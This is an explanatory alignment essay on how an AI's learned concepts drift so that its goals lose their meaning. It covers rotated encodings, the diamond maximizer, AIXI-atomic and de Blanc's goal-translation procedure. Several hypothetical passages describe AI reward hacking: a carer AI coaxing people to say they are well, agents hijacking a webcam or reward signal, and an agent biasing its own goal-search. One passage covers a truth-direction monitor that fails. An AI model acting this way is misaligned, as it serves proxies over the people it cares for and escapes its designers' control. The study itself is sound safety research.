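# How to Constrain an AI's Learned Concepts So That Its Goals Keep Their Meaning

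## What referent drift is and how it breaks a loaded goal

Referent drift happens when an AI's own learning changes what its goal refers to in the world in a way its designer did not intend. The goal's wording and the code that computes it can stay the same while the concepts they depend on change. "Referent drift" is not a settled term. Researchers also write about ontological crises, ontology identification, representation drift and semantic drift, each of which covers part of the same topic.

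The problem applies most directly to what Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, called Friendly AI, a very capable AI that reliably benefits humanity. Its builders must give it the intended values as the goals it acts on, a task the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses as value loading in *Superintelligence* (2014).

Suppose an AI looks after an elderly woman, and its designers want her to be well. The AI has representations, which are internal states that encode something about the world, such as her condition this morning. A concept is a learned representation that sorts situations into kinds, here those in which she is well and those in which she is not. The AI's concepts and the relations among them make up its world model (or ontology), which it uses to make predictions. The referent of the concept "she is well" is what it picks out in the world, her actual health. A readout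 is the function that turns a representation into a score the AI acts on. The designers care about the referent, but the AI acts on the readout, and learning keeps changing the representations that connect the two.

### Why nobody can write the concepts by hand

Bostrom's argument starts with the claim that a definition of "well" or "person" must be expressed in the AI's programming language, and finally in machine operators and the addresses of memory registers. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading group's notes on his chapter, reproduces the passage. *The concepts problem*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, presents the same difficulty as the task of writing a parser that takes raw video and sound and returns 1 for a human and 0 otherwise.

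Programs that do this sort of job well come from training. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, note that it is easier to write a program that finds a good machine-translation system than to write the translation system itself. They also start from goals that require a system to work out many things its designers do not know. Freezing such a system's vocabulary at the start would defeat the purpose of building it.

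Timing is also a problem. Bostrom points out that an unintelligent agent may be unable to represent any humanly meaningful value, while a superintelligent one may resist having its goals replaced. One of his suggestions, motivational scaffolding, gives the machine provisional goals and replaces them with the intended ones once its concepts are good enough. This attaches the goal to a decent concept at the time of the swap, but the machine keeps learning afterwards, so the concept may still change.

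Goals cannot bypass the world model, either. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) gives the stock example of an AI whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Its model of the world must include paperclips, or it has nothing to count. The designer therefore needs some control over the system's concepts without having to define each one. The candidate is a high-level constraint, a requirement on the basis or organisation of the concepts that leaves their detailed content to learning.

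### Harmless change and three routes to drift

Most changes to a representation do no harm. If someone repaints a thermometer's Celsius scale in Fahrenheit, the encoding (the number) changes, but the referent is still the temperature of the room. The change causes trouble if a thermostat uses that number and still switches the heating off at 20, because 20 on the new scale is below freezing.

The thermostat illustrates one route to drift, in which the encoding changes while the readout stays fixed. The machine still has all the information, but the part that computes the score reads from the old place or uses the old units.

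Referent drift can also happen when the AI adopts a new world model in which an old concept has no counterpart, or has several. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who calls this "model splintering", gives examples from physics in the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022). The ether disappeared from physics altogether, while "temperature" came to have two counterparts, the physicist's derivative of energy with respect to entropy and the felt quality of a hot day. A goal stated in terms of the old concept then refers to nothing, or it is unclear which counterpart it refers to. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis.

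A category's boundary can also spread to new members. A car in a new colour is, uncontroversially, still a car. Armstrong's more interesting example is the sentence "all men are created equal", which later generations extended to women. He counts this as a successful extrapolation, but it is also referent drift by the definition above, because the sentence's writers did not intend it. The definition therefore covers some improvements, and a designer who froze every boundary would lose those too. The three routes also overlap. Armstrong puts the car in a new colour and the change of ontology at opposite ends of one continuum.

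### A rotation that leaves every prediction alone

The shifted encoding is the easiest of the three to underestimate, because no test of the system's predictions will detect it.

Suppose one unit in the carer AI holds w, which is 1 when the woman is well and 0 when she is not. Another holds s, which is 1 when she says she is well and 0 otherwise. The representation is the pair h = (w, s). The goal depends only on the first unit, so its score is 1 when she is well and 0 when she is not, whatever she says.

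Further learning now rotates the pair by 30 degrees. The first unit comes to hold 0.87w + 0.5s, and the second −0.5w + 0.87s (0.87 and 0.5 are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees). No information is lost, because the two new numbers still determine w and s. Later layers, which predict such things as whether she will eat breakfast or ring her daughter, used to multiply h by a weight matrix W. They now receive Qh, where Q is the rotation, and learning changes their weights to WQᵀ. Because QᵀQ is the identity, they compute WQᵀQh = Wh, so every prediction stays the same.

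The goal's readout was not adjusted. It still reads the first unit, so it now assigns a value of about 0.87 to her being well and 0.5 to her saying so. Suppose the system looks after a hundred people like her, none of whom are well or claim to be. Making one of them well takes 5 units of effort, getting one to say they are well takes 1, and the system has 100 units of effort available.

| Use of the effort | Score before the rotation | Old readout after the rotation | Rotated readout after the rotation |
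|---|---|---|---|
| Make 20 people well | 20 | 17.3 | 20 |
| Get 100 people to say they are well | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Under the old readout, the plan that produces the words easily outscores the first plan, even if the twenty people who recover also say so, which raises the first plan's score only to 27.3. If the rotation had gone the other way, the weight on the words would have been −0.5, and the system could have raised its score by keeping people quiet about their recovery.

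The last column shows the repair, which is to rotate the old readout vector, (1, 0), along with the encoding. This gives (0.87, −0.5). When we apply this to the new pair, the terms in s cancel and the terms in w add up to exactly w. The repair is easy for anyone who knows Q, but training for prediction does not supply it. The two arrangements predict equally well, so predictive accuracy alone does not determine the basis. Training corrects later layers that no longer match the encoding, because the mismatch makes predictions worse, but it does not correct a mismatched goal readout, which has no effect on predictions.

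Real language models have the same freedom. A theorem by Ashkboos and colleagues, restated in *QuaRot* (2024), shows that the states passed between a transformer's blocks can be rotated without changing the output, provided the weights are adjusted to match. This works despite the nonlinear steps inside each block because the block's input weights cancel the rotation before the nonlinearity and its output weights restore it afterwards, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. One common kind of normalisation, which subtracts the mean, does not allow arbitrary rotations. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) notes that such changes "generally can go undetected" in tests for whether one model derives from another.

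Ordinary training does something close to this in small models. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared an early and a late checkpoint from one training run of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters. His fixed readout was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal states into separately readable features and rebuilds the states from them. It explained 0.91 of the variance in the states it was trained for, but on the other checkpoint the figure fell to −0.86, which is worse than guessing the average every time. A goal attached to the early readout would have been worthless by the end of the run. One fitted rotation brought the variance explained back to 0.73. The match with the toy example is imperfect, since the later checkpoint had learned a great deal and made different predictions, and the gap between 0.73 and 0.91 suggests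 that rotation was not the whole change. McCann also has not tested frontier-size models.

Separate training runs differ even more. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer language models on the same text from different random starts. Two equally good models represented their intermediate concepts in bases 89.7 degrees apart on average, about what chance would produce, although their output directions broadly agreed. He then chose a basis at random before training and penalised the model whenever activity along one of its axes correlated with activity along another. Seven of eight runs trained successfully and adopted his basis. Their benchmark scores stayed in the normal range, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.1 to 19.5. This is direct evidence that a designer can fix something about the basis in advance with little loss of performance. However,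 the penalty doesn't determine which axis will carry which concept, and a designer needs to know that to specify a goal.

Identifiability theory studies how far data and a training objective determine what a model learns. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a proof for a family of models that includes language models. Under a mild condition on the variety of the models' representations, identical predictions fix the final representations only up to an invertible linear map, which may stretch and shear as well as rotate. The paper also shows that two models can make almost identical predictions, by the usual measure, even when no linear map aligns their representations.

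Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the analysis to inner layers, where two perfectly trained copies agree up to rotations, reflections and shifts, plus an error that grows as later layers distort distances more. They also distinguish between getting the same representation from every training run and getting one that matches a real factor behind the data. Value loading needs the second. Independent component analysis, a standard statistical technique, can remove most of the leftover rotation, but it leaves the order and signs of the axes undetermined. If the sign of a readout for "she is well" is flipped, an AI that uses it as a goal will promote illness instead of health.

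A fixed readout can fail even without further training of the model. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a "factuality" direction in the activation space of Google's Gemma 3 model, along which true and false answers separate. They fitted it on general yes/no questions and included prompts telling the model to answer everything backwards, so that the direction would not merely track what the model was about to say. Then they replayed a conversation in which a model comes to claim consciousness. Answers to general science questions stayed roughly in place, but for questions on the topic of the conversation, the false answers moved to the "factual" side. The researchers think the model may be taking on a role that the conversation cues, so it is unclear whether the encoding of truth moved or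 the direction never tracked truth alone. In either case, a monitor or goal built on that direction would have gone wrong.

After the rotation, the carer AI knows exactly as much about who is well as it did before, but its goal is no longer correctly linked to that knowledge. This is a small counterexample to a well-known objection to the value-loading problem. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that a machine able to manipulate people would need a good understanding of what people consider moral, and that once it has that understanding, it is hard to see the technical difficulty in getting it to follow that morality. Davis is right that capable systems will have the concept, but keeping the goal attached to it is a separate problem.

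### How drift reaches each kind of value loading

Goals written in code have to refer to something, whether a memory address, a variable or a kind of object in some theory. The designer may not know what the world is ultimately made of, and even if she does, she may not know how the AI will represent it. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, calls these the unknown substrate and the unknown representation. Code that reads the right variable today will keep reading that variable after learning has changed what it represents.

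Goals learned from examples or feedback can also drift, even though people can check them against cases. If the people who are well also say so in every case checked, the rotated carer AI scores 1.37 for each healthy person and 0 for each sick one. This is the same ranking as before, so the AI passes the check. Armstrong describes a toy system with the same weakness. It learned from smiling faces captioned "happy" and unsmiling ones captioned "sad", but nothing in its training distinguished the expression from the caption, and it failed once it could edit the captions. *Can few shot learning teach AI right from wrong* adds that the true explanation of any set of training examples is that humans picked them, so a cleverer learner may fit the examples by modelling the people who picked them. Continued feedback helps only to the extent that raters can observe patients' health directly, because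 raters who rely on what patients say will reward the drift.

Instructions to defer to people rely on only a few concepts, such as "person", "ask" and "approve", but the AI has to learn those too. Demski and Garrabrant ask how a system can identify humans robustly, and warn that merely decent object recognition could lead back to wireheading, in which the system seizes control of its reward signal. Davis proposed that an AI do nothing that most people on a list of admirable people would have seriously disapproved of. Everyone on the list would be dead, so the AI could not influence their preferences. A member of the reading group replied that if books define who these people are, the AI could rewrite the books. Living people can object, but this helps only if the system still counts them as people and their words as an objection.

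### Four questions to ask of a constraint

1. Can it be written before anyone knows what the AI will learn? A constraint that names a particular unit or direction fails at once, because the next training run will put the concept elsewhere. Demski and Garrabrant offer some encouragement here: human values live in high-level models of the world, with people and chairs in them, and so they outlast upheavals in physics. What happens when the high level itself shifts, they leave open.

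2. Does it survive further learning? It has to hold the encoding still or carry the readout along with it, and it has to say something about kinds that split, vanish or take in new members.

3. Does it pick out the intended thing and not a stand-in? Armstrong imagines an AI trained on videos of happy people. "Make more such videos" fits the training data perfectly, better than "make people happy" does. He believes that an AI with a good world model could find the intended meaning not far behind, and says that he has not proved it.

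4. Does it hold when the AI optimises hard for it? In the carer example the words become the better buy once the tangent of the rotation angle exceeds the ratio of their cost to the cost of health. At a fifth of the cost, that takes a rotation of 11.3 degrees. An AI that finds a way to get the words for a hundredth of the cost needs only 0.6 degrees, so an error too small to matter in a weak system can decide what a strong one does. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse under pressure to control it, and Demski and Garrabrant suggest a test: consider what would happen if the AI actually maximised the function.

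## The diamond maximizer: a goal written for one theory of matter

The diamond maximizer is a thought experiment with an exactly defined goal, so any trouble with that goal can't be blamed on vague wording, as the carer AI's trouble could be blamed on the word "well". In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked for a description of a program that, on an impossibly large but finite computer, would turn as much of the universe as it could into diamond. He chose diamond because physics allows an exact definition. A carbon atom has six protons in its nucleus and any number of neutrons, and diamond is carbon with each atom covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The score for a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way, with each atom's time measured along its own path, as relativity requires.

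A goal this precise involves no complicated human values, and it leaves a maximiser little room to find a high-scoring arrangement that nobody would call diamond. The huge computer makes speed irrelevant, but the agent would still have to protect its hardware, build helpers that share its goal and deal with other agents able to predict it. Yudkowsky therefore also describes an "unreflective" version, which runs on a computer set apart from the rest of physics and never meets such agents. He thinks the main difficulty left is ontology identification, finding the things a goal refers to inside a world model that the designer did not write. He counted even this version as unsolved. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented that he doubted it was much easier than the problem people care about. He may be right, but if nobody can write the program even for diamond, the complexity of human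 values cannot be the only difficulty.

### Why no rule finds diamond inside a predicting program

The natural starting point is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. Each turn, it receives an observation and a reward, both as numbers, and outputs an action. Its hypotheses are computer programs, one for every computable way its actions might lead to its inputs. An n-bit program starts with a weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. AIXI drops programs that predict badly and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those that remain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound of a formal measure of intelligence, and adds that neither the agent nor the measure is computable. A finite version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than l bits that run in less than time t.

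Suppose a designer wants this agent to maximise diamond instead of reward. She needs code that takes a successful program and returns the amount of diamond in the world it models. Only the program's outputs have a known meaning, because they have to match the bits from the agent's webcam. One program might simulate the world atom by atom. Another, in an example from the Arbital entry on ontology identification, simulates a large universe, finds a civilisation that evolves there and induces it to predict the webcam. To measure diamond using that second program, the designer's code would have to locate the civilisation, decode its thoughts and find a concept resembling diamond, and even then it would get an answer only if someone there had worked out how much diamond exists outside their universe. The two programs can make identical predictions, so their outputs don't reveal which kind of program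 the code is reading.

The designer could instead reward pictures of diamond on the webcam. This goal would be very stable, because the format of the camera's data would stay the same however much the theory of physics changed. But the agent would earn the most reward by building a device that takes over the webcam and shows it pictures. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, raise the same objection to the intelligence measure that AIXI maximises. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended AIXI to a wider class of utility functions, which assign a value to each possible history of interaction. Such a history is still a record of the agent's inputs and outputs, so the designer must still specify how that record relates to carbon in the outside world.

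Soares and Fallenstein describe the technical problem as how to evaluate a goal defined in terms of atoms when the agent's hypotheses are Turing machines. They also ask which types of world model make this possible. A designer can act on the answer, because she chooses what types of model the agent may build.

### An agent that can imagine only atoms

In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky tries a very strict choice. His imaginary programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and they restrict the agent's hypotheses to simulated universes of classical atoms. He calls the result AIXI-atomic. Each atom is a token with a type number, 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The code for diamond only has to count the type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four type-6 tokens, and it works on every hypothesis because they all share this format. Yudkowsky sets aside two further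 difficulties by assuming that the simulation's rules include whatever patches they need to reproduce everything the programmers have observed, and that the agent has a fixed rule for turning simulated light on its webcam into camera bits.

Then the agent sees experiments that reveal the nucleus. None of its hypotheses contains protons or quantum fields, and the simple atomic worlds predict the results badly. But an atomic world can contain a computer, built of atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. Yudkowsky argues that this will be the simplest available hypothesis that fits the data.

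A preference for simple hypotheses only delays the outcome. Suppose the giant computer takes 5,000 more bits to describe than a plain atomic world, which makes it 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ times less probable at the start. Suppose also that the computer hypothesis predicts every bit of the new results correctly, while the atomic hypothesis gives each bit even odds. Each bit of data then doubles the computer's relative probability. The two are equally probable after 5,000 bits. After 5,010 bits, or about 630 bytes, which is less than a thumbnail photograph, the computer is about a thousand times more probable.

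The counting code still works as written, and it counts type-6 tokens in the outer universe, where the agent's model places the computer. In that model, a diamond on Earth is a pattern in the computer's memory, so turning a mountain of graphite into diamond would change the score only through its incidental effects on the atoms that store the simulation. The agent would choose actions for their effects on atoms outside the simulation. Those atoms do not exist, and Yudkowsky says it is not obvious how the agent would behave.

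The programmers had completely frozen the agent's vocabulary, so neither its representation of carbon nor the readout ever changed. The goal still lost its referent, because the parts of the best model in the permitted format no longer corresponded to parts of the world. Freezing concepts is therefore an unsafe way to prevent drift, as well as a crude one.

Letting other kinds of universe into the hypothesis space is not enough either. The agent ranks an action a by its expected score, the sum over worlds w of P(w) × U(a, w). If the code finds no carbon tokens in worlds made of quarks and returns the same number for all of them, those worlds add the same amount to every action's score and don't affect the ranking. An agent that is 99.9999 per cent sure it lives in a world made of quarks would then choose its actions using only the remaining millionth of its probability, just as it would if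 it thought quarks were impossible.

Today's programmers know about quantum mechanics and would not make this particular mistake. Yudkowsky replies that physicists have had their present picture of matter's basic constituents for less than a century. He adds that the trouble will probably arrive well before an agent discovers any new physics, because the agent is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamond first.

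### Rebinding, and how far apart two theories can be

After learning nuclear physics, a sensible diamond maximizer would decide that a carbon atom is "really" an atom whose nucleus has six protons, and would go on as before. Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding, and nobody had a candidate formula for it when he wrote the Arbital entry. He suggests that people have the same difficulty connecting old desires to a new picture of the world when they learn that there are only atoms and the void, and then cannot see where love or persons fit in.

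How hard rebinding is depends on how the two theories are related, and philosophers of science have long studied such relations. Pärnpuu (2016) draws on their work in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, to argue that ontology identification is several problems of unequal difficulty. Many of them concern granularity, which is how finely a description divides a thing into parts. For example, water can be described as a collection of molecules or, more finely, as hydrogen and oxygen atoms.

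In the easy cases, the two vocabularies are connected by a bridge law: "x is a carbon atom if and only if x is an atom whose nucleus has six protons", for example. The agent can substitute the right-hand side wherever its goal mentions carbon. The philosopher Ernest Nagel based his account of scientific reduction on such laws, and a standard example of this kind of reduction is the molecular theory of heat.

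Multiple realizability makes a bridge harder to write, because one higher-level kind may correspond to many lower-level kinds. Pain, for example, corresponds to different brain states in people and chimpanzees, and blue eyes to different combinations of genes. The right-hand side of the bridge is then a list, and we may not know whether it is complete. Pärnpuu points out that an agent that knows of only one genetic route to blue eyes would not realise it faced this problem.

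Incommensurability is an even harder problem. Paul Feyerabend held that "mass" in Newton's theory and "mass" in Einstein's have no logical relation, although both theories predict the motions of the planets very well. More data on those motions would not connect the two concepts. Pärnpuu concludes that an agent would need some understanding of the theories themselves, but leaves open what that would take.

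By Pärnpuu's scale, AIXI-atomic fails an easy test. A chemistry student can state a bridge law for carbon, but the agent cannot, because its hypothesis language has no way to describe a nucleus as part of the real world. The choice of language therefore matters before the difficulty of translation does. Pärnpuu's scale also gives an agent no procedure for telling which sort of change it is facing, and the thesis itself says that most real cases mix several.

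### A language with readable parts

AIXI's hypothesis language is so general that the designer can't read its models, while AIXI-atomic's is too restrictive to describe the world. The Arbital entry proposes a language between the two, able to express any computable pattern of observations but using models whose parts have a known kind of meaning. Yudkowsky calls a prior over such models a transparent prior. His deliberately unrealistic example is the dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows showing which of them influence which from one moment to the next. A goal can refer to causes in such a network but not in an arbitrary program. A richer language would have objects, causal relations and categories arranged in a hierarchy. The hope is that the simplest successful model in that language would already include diamond in a list of categories the designer knows how to find,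 perhaps as number 803,844.

She cannot know the number beforehand, so she writes a program that searches for a structure. In Yudkowsky's example, the program looks for things made of six smaller things of one kind, near six of a second kind and six of a third, and bonded in a tetrahedral pattern to four things like themselves. The smaller things are electrons, protons and neutrons. The agent learns a model, the program finds whatever in it fits the description, and the matches count toward the agent's score. When the agent revises the model, the program runs again.

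This is the clearest statement of a high-level constraint, as defined earlier. The designer fixes the form of the language and the structural description, and the system learns the categories, their number and order, and the laws that connect them. This approach would also handle the carer AI's rotated encoding, because the program would search for the concept again instead of relying on its old location.

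The description is itself written from within a theory, though. The table runs three versions of it on the two models of matter.

| What the search program looks for | In a model with indivisible atoms | In a nuclear model |
|---|---|---|
| A type-6 token bonded to four type-6 tokens | Diamond | Nothing |
| Anything bonded tetrahedrally to four things of its own kind | Diamond, but also crystals of silicon and germanium | The same |
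| The same pattern, in things made of six electrons, six protons and six neutrons | Nothing | Diamond, except where other isotopes of carbon occur |

A description of diamond loose enough to still apply after the theory of matter changes also covers silicon, and tightening it to exclude silicon makes it work in only one of the theories. A cleverer description might avoid both problems, but someone would have to write it without knowing the next theory, which is a milder form of the original difficulty.

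The restriction on the language can also fail as it did for AIXI-atomic. A language that can express every computable pattern can express a simulator, and Yudkowsky concedes that a Bayesian network might have no natural way to represent the environment except by simulating some other program that does. The outcome therefore depends on which description is shortest, and banning opaque models does not determine which one that is. Optimisation adds another danger, because an agent that scores whatever the search program finds could gain by influencing what it finds. The entry lists among its unfinished work an analysis showing that the agent would have no motive to bring about a world in which the search gives a convenient answer.

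Commenters on the Arbital entry object to the whole approach. They argue that nobody would hand-write a goal in a fixed ontology, and that whatever mechanism first taught the agent what a "programmer" is could teach it again under a new physics. More likely, they say, the agent would revise its beliefs about what the word refers to along with its other beliefs. This is a serious point about prediction, and it suggests that the giant atomic computer is an artefact of bad design. It gives less reason to think the score would follow the revised beliefs, since in the carer example the beliefs stayed perfect while the score went wrong. The commenters accept that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world.

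### Models with several levels

Yudkowsky thinks the largest gap is in the theory of world models. A realistic agent would model the world at several levels instead of simulating every atom. It would think about wings when designing an aeroplane, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when building a reactor, and it would know in principle how these fit together. If "diamond" were defined at an upper level of such a model, new physics would mostly change the levels below, and the links between levels might suggest how to rebind the goal. But the Arbital entry reports that nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory over such multi-level maps, even with infinite computing power. A solution would have to leave the lower level mostly unfilled, handle uncertainty at both levels and include a prior over possible maps, so that the agent could learn its own map instead of depending on one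 made by hand.

Thane Ruthenis's *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025) sketches part of an answer. The method starts with a set of low-level variables. For every subset, it defines a new variable that holds the information common to all members, then removes whatever a larger subset already accounts for and deletes any variable left empty. The remaining variables form a hierarchy. In a shop's stock list, the top might hold what all products share, the next level what makes some of them toys, a lower level what makes some toys cars, and the bottom the details of one Lego car. Branches can have different depths, so the method does not need the same set of levels for the whole universe.

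Shared information is not enough for objects like dogs, because the information that atoms belong to a dog is in their arrangement, not in any single atom. Ruthenis adds variables for this joint information, but the resulting model is no longer the shortest. For example, two independent random bits contain two bits of information, and a description that also records whether they differ uses three. The extra length is awkward for a scheme that relies on compression to find the right structure. The sketch also assumes that simple functions can extract these variables almost exactly.

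### Recent work on restricting a model's structure

*Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (Ruthenis, 2025) makes compression central to a wider programme, which aims to produce a world model that has no agent attached and that people can read. The learning process measures complexity by length in a language people already understand, such as Python, and looks for the shortest description. If Python suits the universe badly, the process will define a better language and write the model in that, much as AIXI-atomic built its computer. Ruthenis accepts this but argues that the definition will still be readable. Using a neural network as the definition would make the description much longer, because every parameter counts towards the length, while a chain of short definitions that starts from familiar terms would add little.

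The argument depends on the universe being describable in small, simple steps. As evidence, Ruthenis points out that people can hold very little in mind at once, yet they understand bodies in terms of organs and organs in terms of cells. This shows that much of the world has this structure, but not that all of it does. Large parts of the programme are also unbuilt, including a method for recognising the same abstraction when it attaches to new low-level variables, as when a mind moves from neurons to a digital copy. Ruthenis reports understanding that problem conceptually but not yet having a formalism for it.

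*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (Q Home, 2025) proposes a different restriction. It orders variables by how easily people can comprehend or control them, favouring those that change slowly and smoothly and have few parts. The agent would build its first model from the easiest variables and add harder ones in stages, so that each model stays close to the one before. Q Home compares the method to a trick for cheating at video games, in which the player loses a life, discards every number in memory that did not fall, and repeats until few are left. Ordering variables this way narrows the candidates but does not separate the intended thing from an image of it. Q Home notes that the video game search often ends with at least two numbers, the lives the player has and the lives the screen displays. The post's ranking of things to do with diamonds likewise puts the stones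 and images of them together at the top.

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how much structure to impose. It describes a system for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must discover. The system writes its world model as a Python program about objects, their types and their relations, keeps notes in English on unsettled hypotheses, and rewrites the program when a prediction fails. With it, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20 of the 25 public games, and its score rose from 1.5 to 78.4 per cent. When a new level brings in new objects, one component turns the current idea of the goal into yes-or-no conditions on the objects the system has found there. This is close to a working case of rerunning the search program after each revision. However, the game rewards the player for reaching the true goal, so a bad rebinding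 soon becomes apparent, whereas nothing in the diamond maximizer's world would reveal a bad rebinding of "diamond".

Courtis and colleagues also compared ways of organising the program, using one demanding game and the same recorded actions each time. The strict version, which had to place each rule inside the type of object it concerned, predicted unseen events worst. It sometimes settled on wrong types early, and those mistakes were very hard to repair. The best version tracked separate objects but could put rules for their interactions in a shared place. One game is weak evidence, but the result suggests that a designer should constrain what a model's state consists of and allow more freedom in the form of its laws, which is roughly what a search for diamond needs.

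*What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) shows how readable goals can be under a constraint of this sort. Its agent builds models in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, using a fixed grammar and predicates that the agent introduces itself. A language model sets the agent practice problems and must write each goal as a logical formula over predicates already declared in the agent's current PDDL model, so the designer can always see what the goal refers to. The system can write new practice goals when the predicates change, but a loaded value has to survive that change.

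### Carbon-14 and the chimpanzee

Even a perfect multi-level model would leave some questions that facts do not answer. An atom of carbon-14 has six protons, like any carbon atom, and forms the same bonds, but it has two more neutrons than the most common form. Programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have meant to include or exclude it. Once the agent knows about neutrons, any new definition of "carbon" will do one or the other.

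Yudkowsky's texts differ on whether carbon isotopes other than carbon-12 count towards diamond. The definition in *Diamond maximizer* allows any number of neutrons, while the sample description for the search program requires exactly six. About 1.1 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons. Under the sample description, an atom counts only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, which has a probability of about 0.989⁵, or 95 per cent. About one atom in twenty in an ordinary diamond would not count, so the agent would have a reason to sort isotopes.

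People don't much care what happens to isotopes, but the Arbital entry gives a parallel case that matters morally, which is whether a chimpanzee is a person in the sense of something we should care about a great deal. The concept "person" developed around whole human beings. Someone who learns that minds depend on brain regions and particular abilities can redefine "person" in those terms, but must then decide how large a frontal cortex has to be and whether recursive language is necessary. Even if we knew all the facts about chimpanzees, the question of whether they are people could remain open. Rebinding the goal settles this moral question, whether or not anyone notices.

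Pärnpuu adds cases in which the world, or people's use of a word, changes while the physics stays the same. A health-care system that defines humans by their biology may do harm when it treats a patient with artificial limbs and a chip in the brain. If a machine built in a slave-owning society had been taught "person" from how people there spoke and behaved, it would have learned a concept we now regard as disastrous. Pärnpuu also objects to giving the machine an idealised definition, because nobody can foresee what a very capable agent would do with it.

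Yudkowsky suggests separating a formal part of the problem from the moral part. One could ask how an agent should rebind "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only isotope, and how it should recognise borderline cases. That seems sensible, and the formal part is already hard. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, explains why no automatic method can be guaranteed to classify the borderline cases correctly. If a concept has no true boundary, there is no fact for the method to find, so a guarantee of safety has nothing to refer to. The agent could instead ask its programmers, provided that its concept of "programmer" is still intact after the revision that made it rebind "carbon".

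## Translating a goal into a new model of the world

A designer can let an AI's world model change freely and constrain only how its goal is translated from the old model to the new one. Each time the model changes, a fixed procedure restates the goal in the new vocabulary. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) was an early attempt to write such a procedure. De Blanc defines an ontological crisis as the situation an agent faces when it upgrades or replaces its ontology and its original goal may not be well defined in the new one. The agent can't plan until it resolves the crisis, because it has no way to rank outcomes.

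De Blanc imagines an agent that must keep part of a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model without atoms, the definition no longer applies to anything. A goal defined on the agent's sensor readings would avoid this problem, but de Blanc rejects it for the same reason that rewarding webcam pictures of diamond fails. He proposes that a programmer write one ontology that she understands and a utility function that scores its states. A procedure then carries the scores over to every other ontology the agent might use, ideally before anyone switches the agent on. This is an answer, for a narrow class of models, to the problem Yudkowsky calls utility rebinding.

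### Matching states by what they predict

Both the old and new models are finite state models, each with a fixed number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁.

The procedure looks for a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, so a new state's utility is the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by probability. A second map, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, takes old states to new ones.

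De Blanc wants the two maps to let either model simulate the other. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings. The procedure therefore picks the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

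Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of the matrices. It measures how badly the second set of probabilities approximates the first. It is zero when they match and infinite when the second rules out something that the first allows. (The printed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes disagree. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

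De Blanc's worked example is a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five cells. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search ten times from random starting points, and the second row of this table shows the best map it found. The last row applies the same map to a different goal, which is not in his paper.

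| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell it maps to | 1 | 2 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 3 | 4 |
| Score if the goal was old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score if the goal was old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the new right end, as most people would expect. The result is less clear for goals about the inner cells. De Blanc notes that translating a state and then back again nearly recovers it. This is true of the end cells, but the new middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276. A goal about an inner cell therefore gives part of its score to a cell that may be unrelated to it.

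Even the good answer, cell 5, assumes that the programmer meant the right end of the corridor. In the old model, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same state, so the utility function could not specify which one she meant. If she wanted the agent beside a socket three steps from the door, it should now stand in cell 4. The procedure chooses cell 5 because the sensors detect the ends of the corridor but not distance from the door.

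### How the best-fitting map can lose the goal

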